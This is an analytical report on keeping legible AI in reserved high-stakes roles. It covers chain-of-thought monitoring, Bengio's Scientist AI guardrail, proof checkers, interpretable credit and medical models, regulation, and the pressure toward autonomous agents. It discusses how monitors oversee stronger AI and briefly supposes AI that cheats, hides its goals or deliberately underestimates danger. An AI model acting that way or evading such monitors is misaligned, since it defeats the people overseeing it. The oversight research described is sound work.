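OpenAI found in 2025 that GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, by reading its reasoning. A reader can notice cheating in a written solution without being able to solve the problem. But this worked because o3-mini was legible too. This kind of oversight requires the overseen system to keep its reasoning in text, and that system's developer may have to accept the monitorability tax. Reserving a few roles for legible AI was appealing because everyone else could use whatever system worked best. Much of that appeal is lost if the overseer can do its job only when the overseen system is also legible.

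### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has proposed an overseer that would not depend on the other system's cooperation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that predicts what will happen but has no goals of its own. It could check every action a more dangerous AI agent proposed, and block or replace any whose predicted harm was above a threshold. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

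*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system called Scientist AI on data with labels that separate what people said from what is true. An ordinary language model trained on many posts about a flat Earth learns to write similar posts. Scientist AI would record only that somebody claimed the Earth is flat, then look for the best explanation of the claim, which is that the person is mistaken. The labels would mark something as fact only if it was a direct measurement, a computation or a proof.

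The predictor learns to estimate the probability of any statement in ordinary language, given the data. It can answer at once, or take longer and average over several possible explanations proposed by a second component, the Explainer. Suppose an agent wants to delete some files to free up space. The Explainer suggests that these might be the only copies, and the predictor gives this a probability of 20%. It estimates a 90% chance of serious harm if they are the only copies and 1% if they aren't. The overall probability of harm is

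0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188

or about 19%. The guardrail then compares this with the risk of doing nothing. It withholds approval if

ln(odds of harm if the action goes ahead) − ln(odds of harm otherwise) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. If the files had a 1% chance of being lost anyway, the left-hand side is about 3.1, and a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block the deletion. The comparison prevents the guardrail from blocking harmless actions just because the situation is already dangerous.

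The system can also show the explanations it considered. An operator who saw the suggestion about the only copies could look for another copy and approve the deletion if there was one. This makes Scientist AI legible in the sense that people can read its reasoning. But a large neural network would still produce the probabilities, and the proposal doesn't require engineers to understand how that network works.

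Bengio therefore bases his case for trusting the predictor on how it is trained. Training rewards it only for explaining a fixed body of data, never for what happens after someone uses its answers. A predictor with the goal of letting a catastrophe through would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many separate questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are very rare among those training could produce, and that nothing in training favours them. Under those assumptions, they prove that the chance of producing a dangerous one is small.

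The proof is about dishonesty, but a weaker overseer can be honest and still fail. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. They also measure safety against the best conclusion one could draw from the data, not against the truth. An ideal Scientist AI would therefore approve a dangerous pipe coating if nothing in the data revealed the danger.

The proposal addresses the SmartVault problem more directly than most. In an April 2026 interview with Bengio, the podcast host Robert Wiblin discussed Scientist AI as a way to ask a model what it believes, rather than what a person would say. The predictor could use alien concepts internally and still answer a question about human ones, such as whether anybody will be hurt. But this works only if the question means the same thing to the predictor as it does to us. Bengio and colleagues rely on the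 labelled data to fix that meaning, and they specify what the labelling must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

### Can it be ready in time?

By late 2026 LawZero had published theory and some experiments but had not released a guardrail. Its listed research includes a study of whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity, and a non-technical overview of the design. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) says LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to existing models. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

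Money is the most obvious difficulty. Bengio argues that Scientist AI need not cost more to train than an ordinary model, since it can use the same kinds of network and mostly the same data. But matching the best ordinary models costs billions of dollars. When Wiblin interviewed him, LawZero had raised about $35 million and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. If an overseer has to be nearly as capable as the system it watches, LawZero has to pay for a frontier model even if it uses that model only for oversight.

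LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to adapt existing open models, which is much cheaper and could soon show whether honesty improves without a loss of ability. The adapted models could be ready first, but the mathematical guarantees wouldn't apply to them, so there would be less reason to trust them.

Bengio doesn't promise that Scientist AI will come fast enough, but he told Wiblin that with stakes this high it would be irrational not to try, and that he saw no better path. He also thinks it could end up more capable than its rivals, because a model that has learned what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since AI companies would presumably be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that the companies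 were too absorbed in their race to consider a different approach.

He has since published the mathematics, but it doesn't settle the matter. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as showing no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper's claim is narrower, because in it competitive performance depends on separate assumptions about how well the predictor can approximate its target. Only a trained model can show whether those assumptions hold.

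A guardrail also has to run every time the agent acts. If judging one explanation of an action takes as much compute as choosing the action did, a guardrail that considers ten explanations raises the total compute to eleven times what the agent uses alone. An operator could use the quick answer for routine actions and save the slow one for cases near the threshold. That would reduce the average compute per action, but the operator would be relying on the quick answer to identify the difficult cases, and Bengio and colleagues describe such quick answers as potentially incoherent and brittle in unfamiliar conditions.

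Bengio's longer-term plan would remove the knowledge gap between the guardrail and the agent by using the same predictor for both. The predictor would estimate whether an action would achieve the user's goal and whether it would be safe, so the guardrail would have access to all the agent's knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise suggests that stronger guarantees would require constraints on the agent itself, especially if it might hide its goals. This may be the best answer to the problem of a weak overseer, but it replaces the unconstrained agent instead of overseeing it. Scientist AI would then have to compete in the general market, which the strategy of reserving legible AI for high-stakes roles had given up.

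### Checking proofs

When a system's output is a formal proof, it hardly matters how much stronger that system is than its overseer. A formal proof is a list of steps written in a precise language, and each step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program called a proof checker rejects the proof if any step breaks a rule. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing one of the best uses for language models, because their mistakes do no damage. The checker is a small program that people have verified, and it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

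An unconstrained system can therefore write the proof while a completely legible one checks it. The checker doesn't need to understand the strategy behind the proof or the system that wrote it. In Engels and colleagues' terms, this game is saturated, because a checker that applies every rule correctly gains nothing from more intelligence. A stronger prover makes the checker more useful, since there are more proofs to check.

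The proofs can be too long for people to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, and a person reading one line every ten seconds would need about 18 working years to finish it. But a person only has to read the statement of the theorem, which is one line long, and trust the checker.

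People have long known how to do the same for software, but it used to cost too much. They write down a property a program should have, such as never writing outside its own memory, and then prove that it holds for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, for a program of 8,700 lines.

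In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal software verification, used Claude to formally verify 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how they started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and look for crashes. A fuzz test can show only that the inputs it tried were safe. Claude proved that no input up to a certain size would cause a crash, and found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

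According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), people writing at the seL4 team's rate would have needed about 18,000 person-years to produce that many lines, though machine-written proofs are probably wordier. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and they hold for a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, each program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

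A program can have all those properties and still be useless. A compression library that returned an empty file for every input would never crash. The checker can only confirm that a program has the property someone wrote down, so people still have to choose the right one. Here they had partly done so already when they wrote the tests. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a software verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the properties and modelling the system become the bottleneck. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, adds that a specification language may be unable to express the property an engineer cares about. TLA+ is a popular language for describing systems in which many things happen at once.

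More ambitious properties need longer descriptions. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents from Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. For example, they proved that an attacker who steals today's keys can't use them to read old messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and rest on about 26,000 lines that describe the properties and the processor's behaviour. People guided an AI agent in writing these specifications. At ten seconds a line, reading the proofs would take nine working years, while reading the specifications would take nine working days. In practice, checking the specifications would take much longer, because a mistake in them could make all the proofs worthless.

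Some of this work can be shared between programs. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a generator that produces the specification for each new case of one type of task, such as translating from one proof language to another. People define the generator once, so the human effort stays constant as the number of cases grows. This suits jobs where correctness means the same thing every time, but it wouldn't help much with a thousand programs that each do something different.

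The software that a proof relies on can fail too. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, a programmer had Claude test a compression library written in Lean, the language Claude used for Fermat's Last Theorem. In 19 hours and more than 105 million test runs, Claude found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that Lean programs need to run.

An operator could use proof checking to control an AI agent wherever a danger can be defined exactly. For example, a company could let an agent install new code only with a proof that the code can't read customers' files. Nobody knows how to define manipulation, or the risks of an unfamiliar chemical, that exactly. For those, an overseer has to estimate the danger, and it may do so less accurately than the system it oversees.

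## Have infrastructure, credit and medicine kept interpretable systems?

Lenders, hospitals and power companies have spent years choosing between systems they understand and systems that perform better, so their experience offers some evidence on whether legible AI can keep a role. The evidence is indirect, because most of their models are far simpler than a general AI. People in these fields usually call a legible model "interpretable".

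### What lenders use

The traditional tool for approving consumer loans in the United States is logistic regression. It gives each fact about an applicant a weight and adds up the results:

log(odds of default) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

A lender can turn the weights into a scorecard, which shows how many points an applicant lost for missed payments. The main alternative is gradient boosting, of which XGBoost is a widely used version. It builds hundreds of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so the lender has no short table of weights to give a regulator.

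Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, built a logistic regression scorecard and an XGBoost model from the same credit records and compared their predictions with what happened to accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. The scorecard's AUC was 0.8653 and XGBoost's was 0.8831, which means the scorecard ranked about 13.5% of such pairs in the wrong order and XGBoost about 11.7%.

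At a cautious cut-off, this small improvement let the lender approve 67.7% of applicants instead of 65.2%, while approving at least 9% fewer people who later defaulted. At the looser cut-offs typical of subprime lenders, approvals rose by less or fell, but the model screened out even more defaulters. Two large lenders, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, paid for the study. Some other estimates of the improvement are higher. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which models that combine many predictors, as XGBoost does, gained 3 to 5 AUC points (0.03 to 0.05).

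This is worth more to large lenders than to small ones. Suppose each extra loan earns $200. A bank with a million applicants a year would make 25,000 more loans and earn $5 million, enough to pay a team of specialists to explain the model to regulators. A credit union with 2,000 applicants would make 50 more loans and earn $10,000. Zhao and Cochran found that adoption is uneven and that small lenders can find the decision daunting.

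According to FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which large banks helped to draft, American financial institutions adopted machine learning decades ago for jobs such as fraud detection, but have been slower to use it for approving loans, for a mixture of regulatory and technical reasons. One likely difference is that fraud detection is an opponent role. Fraudsters adapt to whatever the bank uses, so a bank with a weak detector keeps losing more money, while a bank with an old scorecard only misses some good loans.

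### The duty to give reasons

Regulation is the other likely difference. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons, in a letter called an adverse-action notice, or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons, which must be factors its system actually scored. It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

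A scorecard produces these reasons almost automatically. One method the CFPB accepts is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. Suppose someone gets 40 points for payment history, where the average is 55; 20 for existing debt, where the average is 30; and 25 for length of credit history, where the average is 27. The notice would list payment history and existing debt.

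XGBoost doesn't assign points to each factor that lenders could compare, so they need a second tool to explain its decisions afterwards. According to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), recent research on credit scoring increasingly combines tree-based models with one such tool, SHAP. SHAP measures how much each factor changes the prediction, averaged over every possible order of adding the factors.

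Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of default for anyone with both heavy debts and a short credit history, and 10% for everyone else. If SHAP adds the debts first, the risk stays at 10% and the short history then adds 20 percentage points. If it adds the short history first, the debts add the 20 points. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each factor 10 points. An applicant might conclude that paying off the debts would remove half the extra risk, when it would remove all of it.

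Small changes to the data or sampling procedure can also materially change such explanations, according to earlier work cited in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*. Two similar applicants might then receive different reasons for the same decision.

However, the law doesn't require lenders to use a model that people can understand. A lender must tell the applicant which factors counted against them, but not how or why, so "length of residence" is enough. It must name the real factors even if nobody can see what they have to do with repaying a loan.

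For three years the CFPB interpreted the law more strictly. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that the bureau had told lenders not to use complex algorithms that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB (2023) added that lenders couldn't choose a reason from its sample form if it was inaccurate. This came close to reserving lending for systems that people can explain. But in May 2025 the bureau withdrew both documents, along with dozens of others (Federal Register, 2025). A new circular restated the duty to give reasons in May 2026, according to Liput's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026). Lenders had this duty throughout, because it comes from the Act and its regulation.

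Banks also have to manage the risk that a model is wrong. In April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on managing this risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) treats more complex models as inherently riskier and calls for more rigorous testing of complex and important models. To check whether a model's design makes sense, banks may examine the theory behind it, use measures of interpretability or compare it with other models. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

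American rules therefore make an opaque credit model more expensive to run, but they don't prohibit it. This reduces the extra cost of choosing a legible system, though an operator may still choose the opaque one if the gain in accuracy is big enough.

### Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that black box models are much more accurate. Her 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, argues that explanations added afterwards are inherently unreliable. An explanation that matched the black box in every case would itself be an accurate, understandable model and could replace it. One that matches in only 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group they are in.

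Rudin also argues that complex models usually have no significant advantage over simple ones when the data are well prepared and consist of meaningful facts such as age and income. Many different models tend to predict about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did.

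Recent comparisons partly support Rudin. *XNNTab* (2025) tested six models on seven tabular (spreadsheet-like) datasets. XNNTab is a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to separate its internal activity into distinct features that people can describe. The models were compared on macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds the members of each category without adding false ones. XGBoost beat the best interpretable model on six of the seven datasets. The gap was 0.02 or less on five of those, which could be noise in some cases, but 0.064 on the sixth.

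The interpretable models differed far more from each other than XNNTab did from XGBoost. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.358, XNNTab 0.955 and XGBoost 0.974. On another, the scores were 0.224, 0.634 and 0.638. Comparing XGBoost only with logistic regression would greatly exaggerate the performance lost to interpretability, because most of the loss came from using an old interpretable model. XNNTab's inventors ran this comparison, so it may somewhat understate the gap between XNNTab and XGBoost.

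Another family, generalised additive models, learns a separate curve for each factor and adds them up:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

A person can see from each curve how, for example, risk changes with income. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that these models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when there is little of it. However, *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reports that versions that learn the curves with neural networks often lag behind XGBoost. One reason is that adding up separate curves can't properly capture cases like the applicant whose debts matter only in combination with a short credit history.

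Hybrid models can recover some of the accuracy a lender loses by not using a black box, while still giving the lender a list of weights to read. One design takes rules such as "heavy debts and a short history" from decision trees and adds them to a logistic regression as extra terms.

Interpretable models can also be slow to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for a sparse structure take significantly longer, which it calls an "interpretability tax". Credit models are small, so lenders can probably accept the extra training time.

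### When a simple model is the wrong rule

A regulator might require interpretable models, even if they were less accurate, to prevent lenders from misusing complex ones. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) examine when this is worthwhile in *Unpacking the Black Box*. In their model, a lender builds the predictor and a regulator with different aims oversees it. The regulator can either require a predictor simple enough to read in full, or allow a complex one and restrict only what a simple explanation of it shows.

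A regulator can restrict lenders to simple, fully transparent models, which can't express everything the best predictor would do, or allow complex models and require explanations, which may not reveal everything a lender has done against the regulator's wishes. Blattner and colleagues prove that full transparency can be the best rule only if the regulator's ideal predictor is easier to describe simply than the difference between what the regulator and the lender want. Restricting lenders to simple models is inefficient if the regulator's and lender's aims differ only a little and good prediction is complicated.

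One study used a credit model that considered over 500 facts about each borrower and learned from data on more than 200,000 borrowers. One of the study's hypothetical regulators wanted to reduce the gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants.

| What the regulator requires | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 |
| A simple, fully transparent model | 3.5 |
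| A complex model, checked with a general explanation | 0.9 |
| A complex model, checked with an explanation aimed at the gap | Close to 0 |

The simple model was also considerably worse than the complex ones at predicting defaults. Anyone could read it, but reading it did little to change its behavior. The regulator got a better result by choosing a specific concern and checking for it. This kind of explanation is useful only while someone still cares about the problem it targets. Goodwin Procter's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) reports that the bureau has since significantly amended its rules on lenders' liability for such gaps.

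Blattner and colleagues are mostly talking about different models from Rudin, so the two disagree less than they seem to. The simple model in the table is a linear regression on a few variables, while Rudin wants the best interpretable model that anyone can find. If XNNTab's results carried over to credit, a regulator could require an interpretable model that loses much less accuracy than Blattner and colleagues' simple model did. Nobody seems to have put such a model through their test.

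### Medicine mostly uses black boxes

By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. The list records each device's name, maker and specialty but not whether anyone can follow how it reaches its results, so it doesn't show how many are black boxes. But most recent imaging products use deep neural networks, and the FDA doesn't require them to be interpretable. A maker has to show its device is safe and works for its stated purpose, often by comparing it with a device already on the market.

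At least one system, IDx-DR, is a partial exception. In 2018 the FDA authorised it to detect eye disease in people with diabetes without a doctor interpreting the image. Its designers trained separate detectors for the signs an eye specialist would look for, such as small haemorrhages, and a further step combines the detectors' outputs. A specialist can therefore understand what each detector is looking for, even though the detectors are neural networks.

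More often, any explanation comes afterwards. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, doubt that this helps much. If a model rates a breast scan as high risk and the doctor disagrees, the highlighting gives the doctor little reason to change their mind, because it shows which areas influenced the rating but not why they should indicate cancer. The explanation also only approximates the model, so the doctor now has to be unsure about the explanation as well as the rating.

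The philosopher Alex John London thinks medicine shouldn't insist on understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still can't say exactly why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. He calls a blanket preference for simpler and less accurate models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no good evidence of some compensating benefit.

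Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model improves patients' health only if doctors use it well. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose a doctor alone is right in 85% of cases. A black box is right in 95%, but doctors follow it only 60% of the time. An interpretable model is right in 92%, and doctors follow it 90% of the time. If doctors' choices to follow the model don't depend on whether it is right, patients get the correct diagnosis in

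- 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85% = 91.0% of cases with the black box
- 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 85% = 91.3% of cases with the interpretable model.

The less accurate model wins narrowly. But if better training persuaded doctors to follow the black box 80% of the time, the black box would reach 93% and win easily. The argument therefore depends on how hard it is to reduce doctors' distrust, and on whether they can tell when a model is wrong. An interpretable model would do better than calculated here if it helped doctors reject its mistakes.

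Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted AI only to point out suspicious areas that they would then examine themselves, and didn't need it to be very accurate. Patients may see this differently. The same paper mentions a citizens' jury in which people were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

The FDA's list shows that makers can get opaque devices to market, but not how often doctors use them or whether patients benefit. Distrust might still limit the use of some of them. But it hasn't led regulators to reserve diagnosis for interpretable AI, and makers have little reason to give up accuracy they can advertise in exchange for interpretability.

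### The grid and the factory

Much of the automatic control in an electric grid doesn't involve machine learning. A protective relay disconnects a line when the current passes a set limit. Operators decide which power stations should run using optimisation software, and engineers specify its goal and constraints. Operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and to predict which equipment is about to fail. They keep power stations in reserve in case a forecast is wrong.

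In some industrial plants, AI has controlled equipment directly. In 2018, Google announced that a system developed with DeepMind was adjusting the cooling in some of its data centres by itself. The local control system checked each instruction against limits set by the operators, who could return to the ordinary controls at any time. In 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa reported that its reinforcement learning system had controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days.

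In Google's design, engineers no longer have to understand why the controller chose a certain temperature, because a simple system they do understand keeps the temperature within safe limits. Simplicity barely hurts that system's performance, since checking a number against a limit doesn't take intelligence. The legible component therefore kept a role, but a smaller one than before. The design works only if the limits cover every important way things could go wrong.

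### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest attempt so far to set rules for high-stakes AI by role. Its high-risk category includes AI that decides who gets credit and AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) summarises the duties of companies that provide high-risk systems, which include risk management, good data, technical documentation, automatic record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.

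Two of the duties concern legibility. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight, and the people responsible must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Separately, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them, but this right doesn't cover AI in critical infrastructure.

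None of these articles requires engineers to understand how a system works internally. A provider could probably comply by supplying a black box with clear instructions and a tool that explains individual results. The Act therefore doesn't reserve these roles for legible systems, though it makes opaque ones harder to justify.

Companies also have more time to comply. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first delay gives companies another 16 months to build opaque systems into their work, which will make those systems harder to remove.

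Recruitment, which the Act also treats as high-risk, shows how that can happen. Punzi and colleagues describe early screening tools that counted the words a CV shared with a job advertisement, which made them fairly transparent but meant they missed a lot of meaning. Most later research represented text as long lists of numbers, and some now uses a large language model for the whole comparison. A company that builds its product on someone else's general model must make the product comply with the Act. But it may be unable to get the technical information it needs, either because the developer keeps it secret or because nobody understands the model well enough to provide it.

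### Three precedents from computing

Software engineers had similar arguments long before modern AI. In the 1970s, the US Department of Defense was paying to maintain programs in at least 450 programming languages and dialects. It commissioned a new language, Ada, meant to be easy to read and to catch many mistakes before a program ran. In 1983 the department began requiring Ada for new mission-critical software, and Congress later wrote a similar requirement into law.

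The rest of the industry mostly chose C and C++. Toolmakers and universities followed the larger market, so Ada projects had fewer tools and fewer trained programmers. Managers could also ask for a waiver. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council report, recommended that the Defense Department keep requiring Ada for warfighting systems and drop the requirement elsewhere, which was very close to the idea of a reserved role. The department dropped the whole mandate in April 1997.

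Engineers still use Ada in aircraft and railway signalling, but its history shows a problem that the simple cost model leaves out. The legible option gets worse when everyone else stops using it, because the tools and skilled people go elsewhere. The same could happen to legible AI if chips, software and researchers all serve the unconstrained market.

Digital Equipment Corporation's security kernel for its VAX computers did even worse, as the company cancelled it in 1990, before its general release. Digital had spent most of the 1980s on the kernel, a layer of software that let several operating systems share one machine without leaking secrets to each other. The company was aiming for A1, the highest security rating in the US government's standards, which required its engineers to write a formal specification of the design, show that the code corresponded to it, and search for hidden ways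 one program could signal to another.

People who worked on the kernel project have since blamed several things, including too few buyers, export controls on highly secure systems, and the lack of features customers expected, such as networking. The government had published a demanding standard but hadn't required enough of its own agencies to buy products that met it. The careful development process also took so long that the market changed in the meantime.

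Certified aircraft software had a much better outcome, although it is also slow and expensive to write. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure would be. At level A, where a failure could cause a crash, engineers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For example, if the software acts when X is true and either Y or Z is true, engineers can meet this rule with four well-chosen tests instead of testing all eight combinations.

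Regulators won't let airlines carry passengers in uncertified airliners, so all manufacturers bear similar certification costs and none can gain a lead by skipping certification. They can also spread those costs over hundreds of aircraft that each sell for tens of millions of dollars or more. Flight control is close to a fixed-standard role, so manufacturers give up little by keeping the software simple enough to check.

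Being able to understand an aircraft's software doesn't guarantee that the aircraft is safe. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software that pushed the nose down did what its specification required. The specification let it rely on a single sensor, which was giving false readings in both crashes.

The standard also keeps out most neural networks, though it doesn't mention them. An engineer can't trace one of a network's million weights back to a requirement, because no requirement explains its value. Aviation regulators have been working on ways to approve machine learning, so this barrier may not last.

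### Why some kept their place

The cases differ most in whether a buyer could legally choose the alternative.

| Case | Could buyers choose something less legible? | Main cost of the legible option | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scorecards | Yes, with more compliance work | Fewer good loans | Still common, but losing ground |
| Interpretable medical imaging | Yes, if the device performs well | Possibly some accuracy | Rare |
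| Simple safety limits in plants | Rarely | Almost nothing | Kept, around smarter controllers |
| Ada | Yes, with a waiver, and freely after 1997 | Fewer tools and programmers | Kept in a few safety-critical fields |
| VAX security kernel | Yes | Long delays and missing features | Cancelled |
| Certified aircraft software | No | Expensive development | Kept |

A rule alone wasn't enough to keep interpretable systems in use. Ada had a mandate for 14 years, but managers had good reasons to seek exceptions because the alternative kept getting better and cheaper. Certified aircraft software is subject to a strict rule, and the alternative also offers little for that job. Simple safety limits survive because the alternative offers little, and they would probably survive under a weaker rule. Credit scorecards are in between. The duty to give reasons slowed the move to complex models, but large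 banks have enough to gain from better predictions that they are working out how to use these models and still comply.

Only some of this applies to general AI. Lenders can choose an interpretable model that is nearly as accurate as a black box because each input already has a meaning, such as income or missed payments. A general model starts from text or images and has to form its own concepts. The nearest equivalent to an interpretable credit model is Gao and colleagues' sparse language model, which needed 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of an ordinary one. Rudin's claim that legibility sacrifices almost no accuracy did not cover models like these.

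There is also less evidence that understanding such models helps anyone make better decisions. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) describe growing concern that much of the research on how neural networks work has had little practical impact. They cite a test in which instructing or retraining a language model often changed its behaviour more effectively than methods based on its internal workings. They also note that most methods need access to a model's weights, which the companies behind the most powerful models often keep private. They are more hopeful themselves, and think people can't fully establish what a model is aiming for without looking inside it.

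Blattner and colleagues' result may support legible systems more strongly in general AI than in lending. Their case for complex models assumes that the bank's aims don't differ too much from the regulator's and that an explanation can reveal most of the difference. A bank wants profit, and a regulator knows roughly how that might lead it astray. With a powerful AI, the developer may not know what the system is aiming for, and the system might hide it. If the difference is large or hard to detect, full transparency is the better choice in their model. But the best predictor for a general job is also extremely complicated, so a fully transparent system would lose far more accuracy than it would in lending. Nobody has made the measurements needed to tell which effect is larger.

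General AI could also take over a role without meeting the rules that protect that role. The American guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, although regulators expect banks to choose suitable controls themselves. A bank that replaced its loan-scoring model with an AI agent would still have to give rejected applicants reasons. But the guidance would no longer cover its loan scoring, even though the agent would be much harder to understand than the old model. The regulators plan to ask banks how they use such systems, and the answers may lead to new guidance.

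## Would stronger unconstrained systems take over the reserved roles?

A gap in the rules is only one way a legible system could lose a reserved role. Operators may abandon it as stronger systems outperform it by a wider margin, or regulators may loosen the definition of "legible" until a stronger system qualifies. Further training may make the legible system harder to understand. It may also keep the role officially while the people in charge rely on another system for their decisions.

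### The pressure to let AI act

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by Gwern Branwen, makes the classic argument that the less restricted system wins. A tool AI only gives people information, as a map program does when it suggests a route, while an agent AI acts by itself. Some people hoped that tools would bring most of the benefits of advanced AI with much less danger, because a human would approve every action.

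Gwern expected agents to outcompete tools that need a person to approve their actions, partly because the person is slow. If an AI needs one second to propose an action and a person needs two minutes to approve it, the pair completes about 30 actions an hour, while an agent working alone completes 3,600. Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and when to consult outside sources.

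The essay is about systems that act, but legible systems can act too, and models that write out their reasoning already work as agents. The essay's point about speed still applies if legibility helps only when someone stops to read the reasoning. Its point about intelligence also applies, because training that lets a model decide how to use its own computing power doesn't favour steps that people can follow.

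Companies have largely made the move Gwern predicted. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes organisations rapidly deploying agents to do internal work and deal with customers.

### Switching systems or changing the definition

In the simple cost model, an operator who bears all the harm drops the legible system once the stronger one adds more than $41 of value per task. If the stronger system adds $5 now and that figure doubles every year, the operator would switch after about three years, even if the legible system had never failed.

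In opponent roles, the people pushing for a stronger system may be the ones most worried about safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. But if a hospital's legible security software can't stop AI-written attacks, its managers would probably be right to replace it.

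A regulator can also keep a role officially reserved but change what qualifies, sometimes with good reason. If people reserved the writing of a critical program for legible AI because they feared hidden memory errors, they could reasonably accept a program from any AI once a proof checker confirmed that it had none, since the new requirement would guard against the same danger. Accepting any system with good test scores would not guard against that danger, because the original worry was about situations that nobody had tested.

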